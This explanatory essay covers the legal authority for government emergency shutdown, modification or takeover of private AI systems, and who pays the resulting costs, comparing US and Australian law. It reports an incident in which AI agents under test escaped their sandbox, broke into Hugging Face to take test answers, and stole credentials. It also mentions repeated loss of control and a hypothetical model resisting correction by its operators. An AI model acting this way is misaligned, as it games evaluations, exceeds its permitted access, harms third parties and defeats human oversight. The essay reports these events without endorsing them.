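# Emergency State Intervention in Private AI Systems: Legal Authority and Who Pays

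## What is a state emergency intervention in an AI system, and what costs does it create?

A state emergency intervention in an AI system is a compulsory act by which a government stops, restricts, changes or takes control of a system that a private company runs, because it believes the danger is too urgent for ordinary regulation or a lawsuit. It raises the legal questions of whether the government may act and who pays for the consequences. A law can settle the first and leave the second open. Both questions became practical in the United States in the summer of 2026, when the government forced one company's newest models offline in June and another company's models broke into a third party's computers in July.

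### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack computer systems, so it had left off the filters that normally block such behaviour. It had tried to cut off their access to the open internet, but the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database.

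The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline Forlini (2026) pieced together in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face stopped it with its own staff and AI tools and reported it to law enforcement. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI's employees began to see signs of it in their own systems only over the following weekend, according to Reuters reporting cited by Forlini. Based on the public record, then, even a government with unlimited powers would not have known which company to send an order to while the attack was under way.

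According to OpenAI's later technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained some internal data and credentials. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer instead of only answering questions.) The agents also got into accounts on four other services and deep into OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

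Each company paid for its own clean-up. OpenAI used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work on a specialised AI chip) to trace what its models had done. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have moved the computing time over from its research budget. Hugging Face closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power to building cyber defences, not as compensation, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) describes a CNN interview in which Delangue said that Hugging Face did not want to sue and that a firm of about 200 people lacked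 the legal resources.

Others did sue OpenAI. In September a New York non-profit asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from unauthorised access to computers. It sought no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In November California's attorney general sued for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits (Newsday, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither suit, as reported, asks for money for Hugging Face, which ended the attack itself and bore its own costs. OpenAI pledged $1 billion to cyber defence in September, but The Standard's *OpenAI commits US1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* lists water utilities, grid operators, local governments and community banks among the first recipients.

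### Who can receive an order

Most people who use a large model don't have a copy of it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, stored on specialised machines in a data centre. Users send requests to those machines over the internet, and the machines run the model and send back answers, so whoever controls the machines can cut off all of these users at once.

An AI system has a developer that built the model, an operator that runs it for some purpose, and a host that owns the machines. These may be the same company or different ones. OpenAI both built the models in the July test and ran the test. Anthropic sells its Fable 5 model on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer, Z.ai, publishes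 the weights for anyone to download. Hugging Face ran its copy on its own hardware, so an order to Z.ai to switch the model off would not have affected that copy.

It is harder for a government to decide whom to address when agents use other people's machines. During the July attack, the agents set up a base in an unsecured service that belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a hosting company. Modal's own infrastructure was sound. To close that base, a government could have written to the customer, Modal or OpenAI, each of which could have stopped a different part of the activity.

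### From a request to a takeover

A request is the mildest step a government can take, and usually the first. It is not strictly an intervention, because the company may refuse. In August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run such tests safely. The Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), also raised possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Requests like this carry weight because enforcement could follow.

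A shutdown order is a legal command to stop a system or cut off access to it. Anthropic received a very similar order at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5 and a less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter was an export-control directive, formally narrower than a shutdown order, that told Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

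Forced modification leaves the system running in a changed form, for instance with one capability disabled or an earlier version restored. The nearest example comes from the same episode. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also turns away more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's account mentions no formal order to change the model, but the product was off the market until the government was satisfied, so the change differed little in practice from an ordered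 one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would explicitly let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle a model as well as to stop it, according to Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The two strongest forms of intervention require hypothetical examples. In a direct intervention, the state's own staff act on the system without relying on the company. For example, on 10 July officers of a national cyber agency could have traced the attack to OpenAI's test machines, entered the network and ended the test themselves, without OpenAI's agreement or knowledge.

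In a takeover, the state assumes temporary control of the company or facility and keeps it running. For example, a model that handles payments for hundreds of banks might begin to resist correction by its operators. Switching it off would stop the payments, so a government might instead install its own administrator at the developer, with authority over the engineers and the data centre, to keep the service running while the banks moved to another one. Takeover is the strongest form of intervention because the owner loses control of every decision, but it may also be the least disruptive form for customers.

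### Four costs, and the cost of being ready

Response costs are whatever anyone spends on finding, stopping and cleaning up after a dangerous AI system. They include both OpenAI's GPU hours and Hugging Face's rebuilt machines, although OpenAI was the source of the trouble and Hugging Face was the victim. The copied code and exposed credentials are underlying harm, which is the damage the system itself did to others. The two categories can overlap, because if Hugging Face ever sued, it would surely claim its clean-up bill as part of its damages. The categories sort losses by cause and do not determine who ends up paying.

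The June directive caused a different kind of loss, called shutdown losses, which a company suffers because its system has stopped or changed. Anthropic went nearly three weeks without general sales of its newest models, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing a report in Forbes, wrote that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had just upgraded. Anthropic did not mention government compensation in either of its public statements. OpenAI took on a similar loss when it decided after July to accept slower research in return for stricter controls, but it was not under an order to do so.

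Customer losses fall on users and on businesses that depend on the system. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would cause larger losses. Those hospitals might get little help from their contracts, since Tech Jacks Solutions warned that standard service agreements typically do not cover a government-ordered suspension.

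Companies that prepare for an emergency also bear a standing cost before anything goes wrong, because they have to build and test a way to cut a system off and keep people on call to use it. US law did not require AI companies to maintain a way to do this when the kill-switch bill appeared in July, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Both episodes show what can happen when companies are poorly prepared. A working nationality check would have let Anthropic go on serving Americans in June. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

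A hypothetical case shows how many different parties can bear the losses. A software firm sells clinics a scheduling assistant that runs on one company's model and another company's machines. The assistant breaks into a payroll provider's systems, and the government orders the host to cut it off, which the host does within the hour. The payroll provider and the government's cyber agency bear the response costs. The software firm, the developer and the host all lose revenue. The clinics suffer customer losses because they have to cancel appointments, and the workers whose bank details leaked bear the underlying harm. Most of those affected had no say in how the developer built or tested the model.

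This division of costs looks even worse if the order was a mistake. Anthropic called the June directive a misunderstanding and found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government's letter gave no details to compare with its account. But if Anthropic was right, the company and its customers bore losses for very little gain in safety.

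### The legal vocabulary

Police power is a government's general authority to restrict private conduct and property to protect public health, safety and order. A taking is state action against private property that requires compensation. Necessity is the rule that allows a person or a state to damage or destroy property to avert a greater imminent danger, often without compensating the owner. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one caused, whether or not one was careless.

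A court could treat the same shutdown as a use of police power (an ordinary safety measure), an act of necessity or a taking. The owner will usually bear the loss in the first two cases, and the public pays in the third. Strict liability is a separate issue, which concerns what a developer or operator may owe to the people its system harmed. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove little more than that OpenAI's agents caused the damage. Under a fault-based rule, the parties would argue about the alert of 27 June and whether OpenAI had set up its test environment badly, as some security researchers told the press.

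California's AB 316, which the non-profit's complaint cites, bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. This is not strict liability, because the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co similarly concludes that responsibility will probably stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the system.

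Ordinary litigation is slow, however. California sued OpenAI four months after a five-day attack. Its complaint also alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. If it happens that often, a remedy that takes months will come too late in nearly every case.

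### Why look at ships and power stations

Governments faced this problem long before AI, for example when a loaded tanker drifted towards a coast or a city's electricity supplier was about to fail. In such cases, the property is private and normally useful, the people in danger are strangers to its owner, and no court can hear the case in time. Three older bodies of law address these emergencies, and each covers part of the AI problem. The law on coastal intervention sets out when a state may act against somebody else's ship. Salvage law governs what a rescuer is paid, including one nobody hired. The law on emergency control of utilities applies when a dangerous or failing enterprise has to keep running. All three address both who may act and who pays, which AI law has barely begun to do.

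The comparison's one large weakness is that a model can be copied. A ship or a power station is a single object, so a state that controls it controls the danger. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its prototype after July because it had never released it, but nobody can do that to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone may download. Copying also changes how compensation is calculated. When a state sinks a tanker, the owner's claim starts from the value of the hull and cargo. Anthropic got its models back on 1 July with their weights intact, so any claim it made would be for lost time and lost customers, which are much harder to price.

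## What can the United States government lawfully do today?

No federal statute lets an official switch off an AI system because it is dangerous. The government has to use powers that Congress wrote for radio stations, foreign enemies, arms factories and power grids, or go to a judge. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the attorney Andrellos Mitchell argued that no government, including the American one, had the legal power to halt a leading AI system in mid-deployment. That was close to right as a reading of the statutes, but the statutes are a poor guide to what the government can get a company to do. In June, two of Anthropic's models came off the market because of a single letter from the Commerce Department.

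Emergency powers as such are plentiful. In 1973 the US Senate's *Senate Report 93-549* counted 470 provisions of federal law that proclaimed emergencies had brought into force, including powers to seize property and control communications. Far fewer would let an official stop or change a named AI system within hours. The main candidates, with the two court routes, are these:

| Power | Key words of the trigger | Time limit | Who gets paid |
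|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706(c), radio | "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency" | None fixed | The owner, for government "use or control" |
| Communications Act, section 706(d), wires | "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides | The owner, for government "use or control" |
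| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | "unusual and extraordinary threat" from largely outside the country | One year, renewable | Nobody |
| Export Control Reform Act | No emergency needed | None fixed | Nobody |
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Lapses unless Congress renews the Act | The supplier, for what the government buys |
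| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an electricity emergency from shortage "or other causes" | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental law | Whoever the parties agree on, or the regulator decides |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A "grid security emergency" that the president identifies in writing | 15 days, renewable | Companies with large, prudent costs they cannot otherwise recover |
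| Restraining order without notice | "immediate and irreparable injury, loss, or damage" | 14 days, extendable | Nobody in advance: the government posts no security |
| Search and seizure warrant | Probable cause that the property is evidence of a crime or a tool for one | 14 days to carry it out | Nobody |

### Closing the wires

People who talk about an American "internet kill switch" usually mean section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The conditions for using subsection (c), the half that covers radio, are broad enough to include an AI model loose on the internet, but the subsection doesn't let the president close a data centre. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publications site, it lets the president close radio stations and any device that emits radio waves and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

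Subsection (d), which covers wire communication, has the opposite problem. Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. Under the text in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the president may "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication". The Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" the transmission, which covers a data centre's fibre connections and might cover the computers behind them. Cutting the connections would stop a model from serving its users, but it would also cut off everyone else whose software runs in the building.

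But subsection (d) requires a state or threat of war, and an AI system that has escaped its operators is neither. A president might meet this requirement if a war were already under way for other reasons. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington referred to "an active military conflict", so a proclamation then would have had some factual basis. The president could then have found that closing a particular data centre was necessary for national security and defence, and issued the order the same day. In theory, this is probably the fastest route to an actual shutdown. But nobody in 1942 had this use of a wartime communications power in mind, and a judge might well ask what the data centre had to do with the war.

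Both halves of the section promise "just compensation" when the government uses or controls a facility, but neither expressly promises it when the government *closes* one. The president sets the amount and certifies it to Congress. An owner who thinks it too low receives 75 per cent of it and may sue for more, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. A government that took over a data centre and kept it running would therefore owe its owner money under the statute, while a government that closed it could argue that it owed nothing. This creates a bad incentive to close facilities, which is usually worse for customers.

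### Foreign threats and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual basis for sanctions. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Such orders can take effect as soon as the president signs them. They would work reasonably well against a foreign company's model running on American servers, since the president could forbid the hosting company to deal with the developer.

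They are hard to apply to an American model. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the July break-in started in an American company's own test, so the government would have to base its case on foreign users, foreign investors or a foreign thief. The Act also exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempts to ban TikTok. A developer would surely argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers.

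Export control is the power that worked. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence before it sends a particular item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. The department can act quickly because it does not have to declare an emergency or hold a hearing, and because the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review.

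Whether the power covers what happened in June remains an open legal question, because Anthropic complied with the directive instead of challenging it in court. Anthropic's foreign users received answers while the weights stayed on its servers, and older Commerce guidance treated remote computing as a service rather than an export. The directive also restricted who could use the models, regardless of the danger, and became a full shutdown only because no nationality check was in place.

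### Factories and power lines

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase industrial output. It lets the president make companies put government orders first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The president could try to use the allocation power to stop a dangerous model from running, by assigning its host's chips to another defence purpose. The Act's definition of national defence supports this use because it includes protecting critical infrastructure. But the Act restricts attempts to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, and a court would notice that the government did not want the chips for their stated purpose. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, with payment, that would have suited the government's aim better, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

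Under a surviving clause of the Act, a company is not liable for damages that result from obeying an order issued under the Act. If a host cut off its customers to comply with such an order, the customers would bear the losses.

Every AI model needs electricity, but the orders listed in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act are for supplying power, not for disconnecting a customer. The section lets the Department of Energy order "temporary connections" and the generation or delivery of power. The department reads it broadly. In 2025 it used the section to stop coal plants from retiring, and according to the law review essay *The President and the Power Grid*, the first of those orders was the first the department had issued without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also used it to let grid operators call on data centres'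 backup generators, which was still an order about supply.

Section 215A comes closer. Once the president identifies a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can give orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a large data centre is arguably a user. The emergency must be a cyberattack, a physical attack or a similar threat to the grid itself. An AI system attacking power stations would qualify, and the secretary might be able to order its data centre off the grid. A model emptying bank accounts or copying itself to other companies' servers would not qualify. A Brown University report also concluded that nobody could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

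### Going to a judge

The government can also go to court, which is slower than issuing a presidential order but requires less inventive legal argument. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The government must have a legal claim, such as a suit to stop a fraud, and the order binds only the people it names and those working with them who know about it. Private claimants normally have to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt, so a company that loses a week's revenue to a mistaken order has no security to claim against.

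Judges have issued such orders in cybercrime cases to let the government intervene directly in private systems. In 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department take action against Coreflood, a network of infected computers run by people it could not identify. The department replaced the criminals' control server with its own, which sent the infected machines a command to stop running the malicious program. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant from a court in Texas to delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers, and most owners learned of it afterwards. Since 2016 the federal rules have let one judge authorise remote searches where suspects have concealed a computer's location, or where the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

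If the FBI had tried this on 10 July, while OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, it would have needed a warrant, which requires probable cause that somebody committed a crime. Computer-crime law requires intent, but probably nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, and a model cannot be a defendant. A warrant would have been easier to get before investigators knew the source, because the attack looked like ordinary hacking and a judge goes by what investigators reasonably believe at the time. The warrant could have let the FBI wipe the base on the Modal customer's service. The models would have kept running at OpenAI, able to set up another base, until somebody traced them there.

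### Acting without a statute, or with an old one

A president who orders a seizure needs authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In April 1952, Harry Truman had his commerce secretary seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no such power, and Justice Black's opinion for the Court found it in neither source. Justice Jackson's concurrence, which later courts have relied on more, sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, weakest when the act goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight".

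Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered a general seizure power in 1947 and decided against it. An AI shutdown today would probably fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither passed nor rejected the kill-switch bill before it. A president could also invoke the constitutional duty to defend the country against attack. That argument would be plausible if a model were disabling hospitals, but weak if it had only broken the rules of a test.

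Recent rulings make it harder to fill the gap by reading an older statute broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" importation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic importance. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Two months earlier, in a preliminary ruling on National Guard troops in Illinois, the Court read the words "regular forces" in an old statute more narrowly than the administration wanted.

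Some old statutes can still be used against AI, and an order is more likely to survive in court if it is narrow and stays close to the statute's wording. The tariff case was about the difference between regulating trade and taxing it, whereas Congress put the words "block" and "prohibit" in the Act. An order forbidding one host to run one foreign company's model would fall well within those words. An order shutting down every large American model under a 1942 clause about wires would face a strong objection under the major questions doctrine.

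Timing favours the government either way. The steel case took eight weeks, which was extraordinarily quick, and the tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Court struck them down. An AI emergency could be over in a weekend, so *Youngstown* has much more effect on whether the company wins afterwards than on whether the government shuts the system down.

### Changing a model: the Pentagon and Anthropic

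The one serious dispute over forced modification began with contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which notes that the threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic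 as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has ruled on whether the second threat could have worked. The government's best argument is that the two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used its model, so an order would have demanded the same software on different terms, and the Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts. Anthropic's best argument is that the Act's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, and it had never supplied Claude for the uses those limits prohibited. That argument would be much stronger if the government wanted the model retrained to stop refusing requests.

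Retraining would in any case take longer than hours. According to the court record, a deployed Claude model cannot be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. Blocking a feature or restoring an earlier version would be quicker. The record also shows that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon's systems, so a shutdown order to Anthropic would not affect those copies.

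Anthropic refused the demand, and on 27 February the administration carried out the first threat. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two procurement statutes, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had argued that a contract negotiation is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted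 the restrictions for two years while praising the product and granting security clearances, the government raised supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the press, and Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, since it had not shown that the matter was urgent. In a real emergency the government could show urgency, so this part of the ruling would be a weaker obstacle to a shutdown order.

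Anthropic lost one claim. It had argued, citing *Youngstown*, that the president lacked authority to order agencies to stop using its products, and the district court held that it had not shown this. An order about what the government buys is much easier to defend than one that controls what a company runs.

The Washington appeals court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation before it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology in wartime. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might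 manipulate Claude’s design". His reasoning depended partly on how fast AI changes. At the May hearing he had said that AI in three months would be totally different from today's, which makes the safety of the current version weak evidence about the next one. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

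Katsas has a point about future versions, but it applies to every developer, since any of them could in theory tamper with its next model. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government's distrust set Anthropic apart, and the two courts disagreed about how much deference that distrust deserved.

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, but the wider ban on business with Anthropic remains blocked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed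 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Neither court decided whether ordering a company to change its model would itself violate free speech. Lin's ruling was about retaliation, so it might not apply to an official who did not mention the company's opinions. A developer would argue that choosing what a model will say is similar to a platform choosing what to display, which the Supreme Court treated as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The government would reply that a model breaking into computers is conduct rather than speech. It could add that Justice Barrett, in the same case, doubted whether decisions handed over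 to an AI count as anybody's speech. The government's argument looks better if the order is to disable hacking tools, while the developer's looks better if the order is to change how a model discusses politics.

Winning did not bring Anthropic any money either. It had told the court that it could lose billions of dollars of 2026 revenue if the measures stood, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already moved a government project to a competitor's model. Lin cancelled the measures and forbade agencies to carry them out, but the federal statute on which much of the case rested allows only "relief other than money damages".

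### Reviews and demands without a statute

The government now examines the most capable models before release, a practice that began with an executive order of 2 June 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a request that companies give the government up to 30 days to assess a model. The order created no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). It could not have done so, because an executive order directs federal agencies and binds private companies only where a statute allows it.

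The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) had called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That seems right. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its June directive ten days after the president signed a voluntary order, so a company considering skipping the review knows that it could receive a similar directive and that the Pentagon can stop buying from it. These separate powers, each with its own legal limits, put pressure on companies to take part in the review.

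The Super Intelligence Force has even less legal authority. Trump announced this task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it soon told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) includes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." No statute gives a director of national intelligence regulatory power over American software companies, so the demand is a request in the sense used earlier. The president could probably make reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government obtain information from industry. The Biden administration used this power in 2023 to require reports from developers of the largest models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Compulsory reporting would help the government learn about an emergency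 sooner, but it would not give anyone a way to stop one.

### Governors and attorneys general

The existing power whose conditions best fit an AI emergency may belong to a governor. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim an emergency in "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property", and its list of examples includes cyberterrorism. The Act does not require a war, a foreign enemy or a threat to the grid. Once an emergency is proclaimed, the governor may "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel", and the Act clearly requires the state to pay "the reasonable value". OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

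This use of the governor's power has obvious weak points. The legislature had bulldozers and hotel rooms in mind, and a company could argue that commandeering property means using it, not switching it off. The governor's authority also ends at the state line, and many of the machines are elsewhere, though the engineers who can send them a command may well be in California. A company would also argue that one state cannot shut down a national service, and a conflicting federal order would prevail. Section 706 alone does not present that obstacle. The congressional report printed in govinfo's *Powers of President* contains a clause that preserves the states' lawful police regulations, except where they affect government communications or the issue of securities.

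Attorneys general rely on the courts, where they can sue under consumer-protection law or for public nuisance and ask for a restraining order on the first day. They have moved more slowly with OpenAI so far, sending a joint letter in August before California sued in November. California's 2025 law on frontier AI provides warning by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let anyone order a model shut down.

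## Which other countries already have powers that reach private AI systems?

Australia has an emergency law of a kind that American officials lack. Under Part 3A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, a minister can order a private company to act in an emergency and, if the company can't or won't, have government specialists intervene in its computer systems. Parliament wrote the law with cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and power stations in mind, not AI. The European Union has a power written for AI models, but it is part of product regulation and works best on models already on sale. Britain, Japan and China would have to rely mostly on general emergency and cyber laws.

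### Australia: orders first, government hackers last

To use Part 3A, the Secretary, who heads the Home Affairs department, must first ask the home affairs minister for an authorisation. The minister must decide personally, and must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it affects critical infrastructure or is likely to. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security, unless the incident relates to a national emergency the government has already declared. Part 3A is available only if no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

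The mildest measure is an information direction, which requires a company to hand over information. The company must comply even if the information incriminates it, though prosecutors mostly can't use it against the company. A government with this power could have questioned Modal Labs in July, before anyone knew that the agents on its customer's machine were OpenAI's.

An action direction requires a company to do something or stop doing something, which covers both shutting down a system and modifying it. The minister may authorise one only if the company is "unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps" to respond. The direction must also be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Breaching it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply.

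Under the "unwilling or unable" test, the department will usually have to ask a company to act before it can order it to. OpenAI would have been an odd case in July, because it was surely unable to respond as long as it did not know that its models were attacking anyone, but a phone call would have made it able to, and probably willing. Anthropic in June is a harder case, because it thought the government had misunderstood the danger. It might have refused a request in good faith, and the minister would then have had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable.

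An intervention request goes to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, which intervenes directly. The Act sets more conditions on these requests. The minister must find that an action direction would not work, and needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. The agency may then alter or delete data and programs, disconnect computers from a network or remove them. Police may use reasonable force against property to get the agency's staff into a building, but nobody may use force against a person. The agency may not attack whoever caused the incident.

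All of this could happen within hours. The minister normally has to show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to comment, but can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose. Ministers can give authorisations and agreements orally if they write them down within 48 hours. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can issue a new one.

The 2021 version of Part 3A applied only to cyber incidents. Amendments passed in November 2024 extended it to all types of incidents, according to a summary by Conventus Law, but intervention requests remain limited to cyber incidents. If a faulty update, rather than a hack, made a hospital's diagnostic model give dangerous advice, the minister could now order the developer to restore the earlier version but could not send the Signals Directorate to do it.

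Whether the Act reaches a particular AI system depends on broad definitions that were not written with AI in mind. An "asset" includes computer programs and data, which should cover a model's weights, and commercial data processing is one of the Act's sectors. The incident has to affect critical infrastructure, but the minister may direct a company elsewhere in a covered sector. If agents were disrupting a large hospital, the minister could therefore direct the operator of the data centre they were running on. The July attack might not have qualified, since Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Australian police also could not force entry to a data centre in another country, such as one in Virginia.

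The Act protects a company that obeys in good faith, and its officers, related companies and contractors, from claims for damages. Customers therefore bear their own losses, as they do under the American Defense Production Act.

The company may not recover its own losses either. The Act requires "a reasonable amount of compensation" if its operation results in an acquisition of property on unjust terms, a test taken from the Australian constitution. In *JT International v Commonwealth* (2012), the High Court held that the law requiring plain cigarette packets was not an acquisition because the government gained no property from it, even though it made tobacco companies' trade marks much less useful. On that reasoning, a developer that had to switch off its model would probably get nothing. It would have a better claim if the government took its servers and used them.

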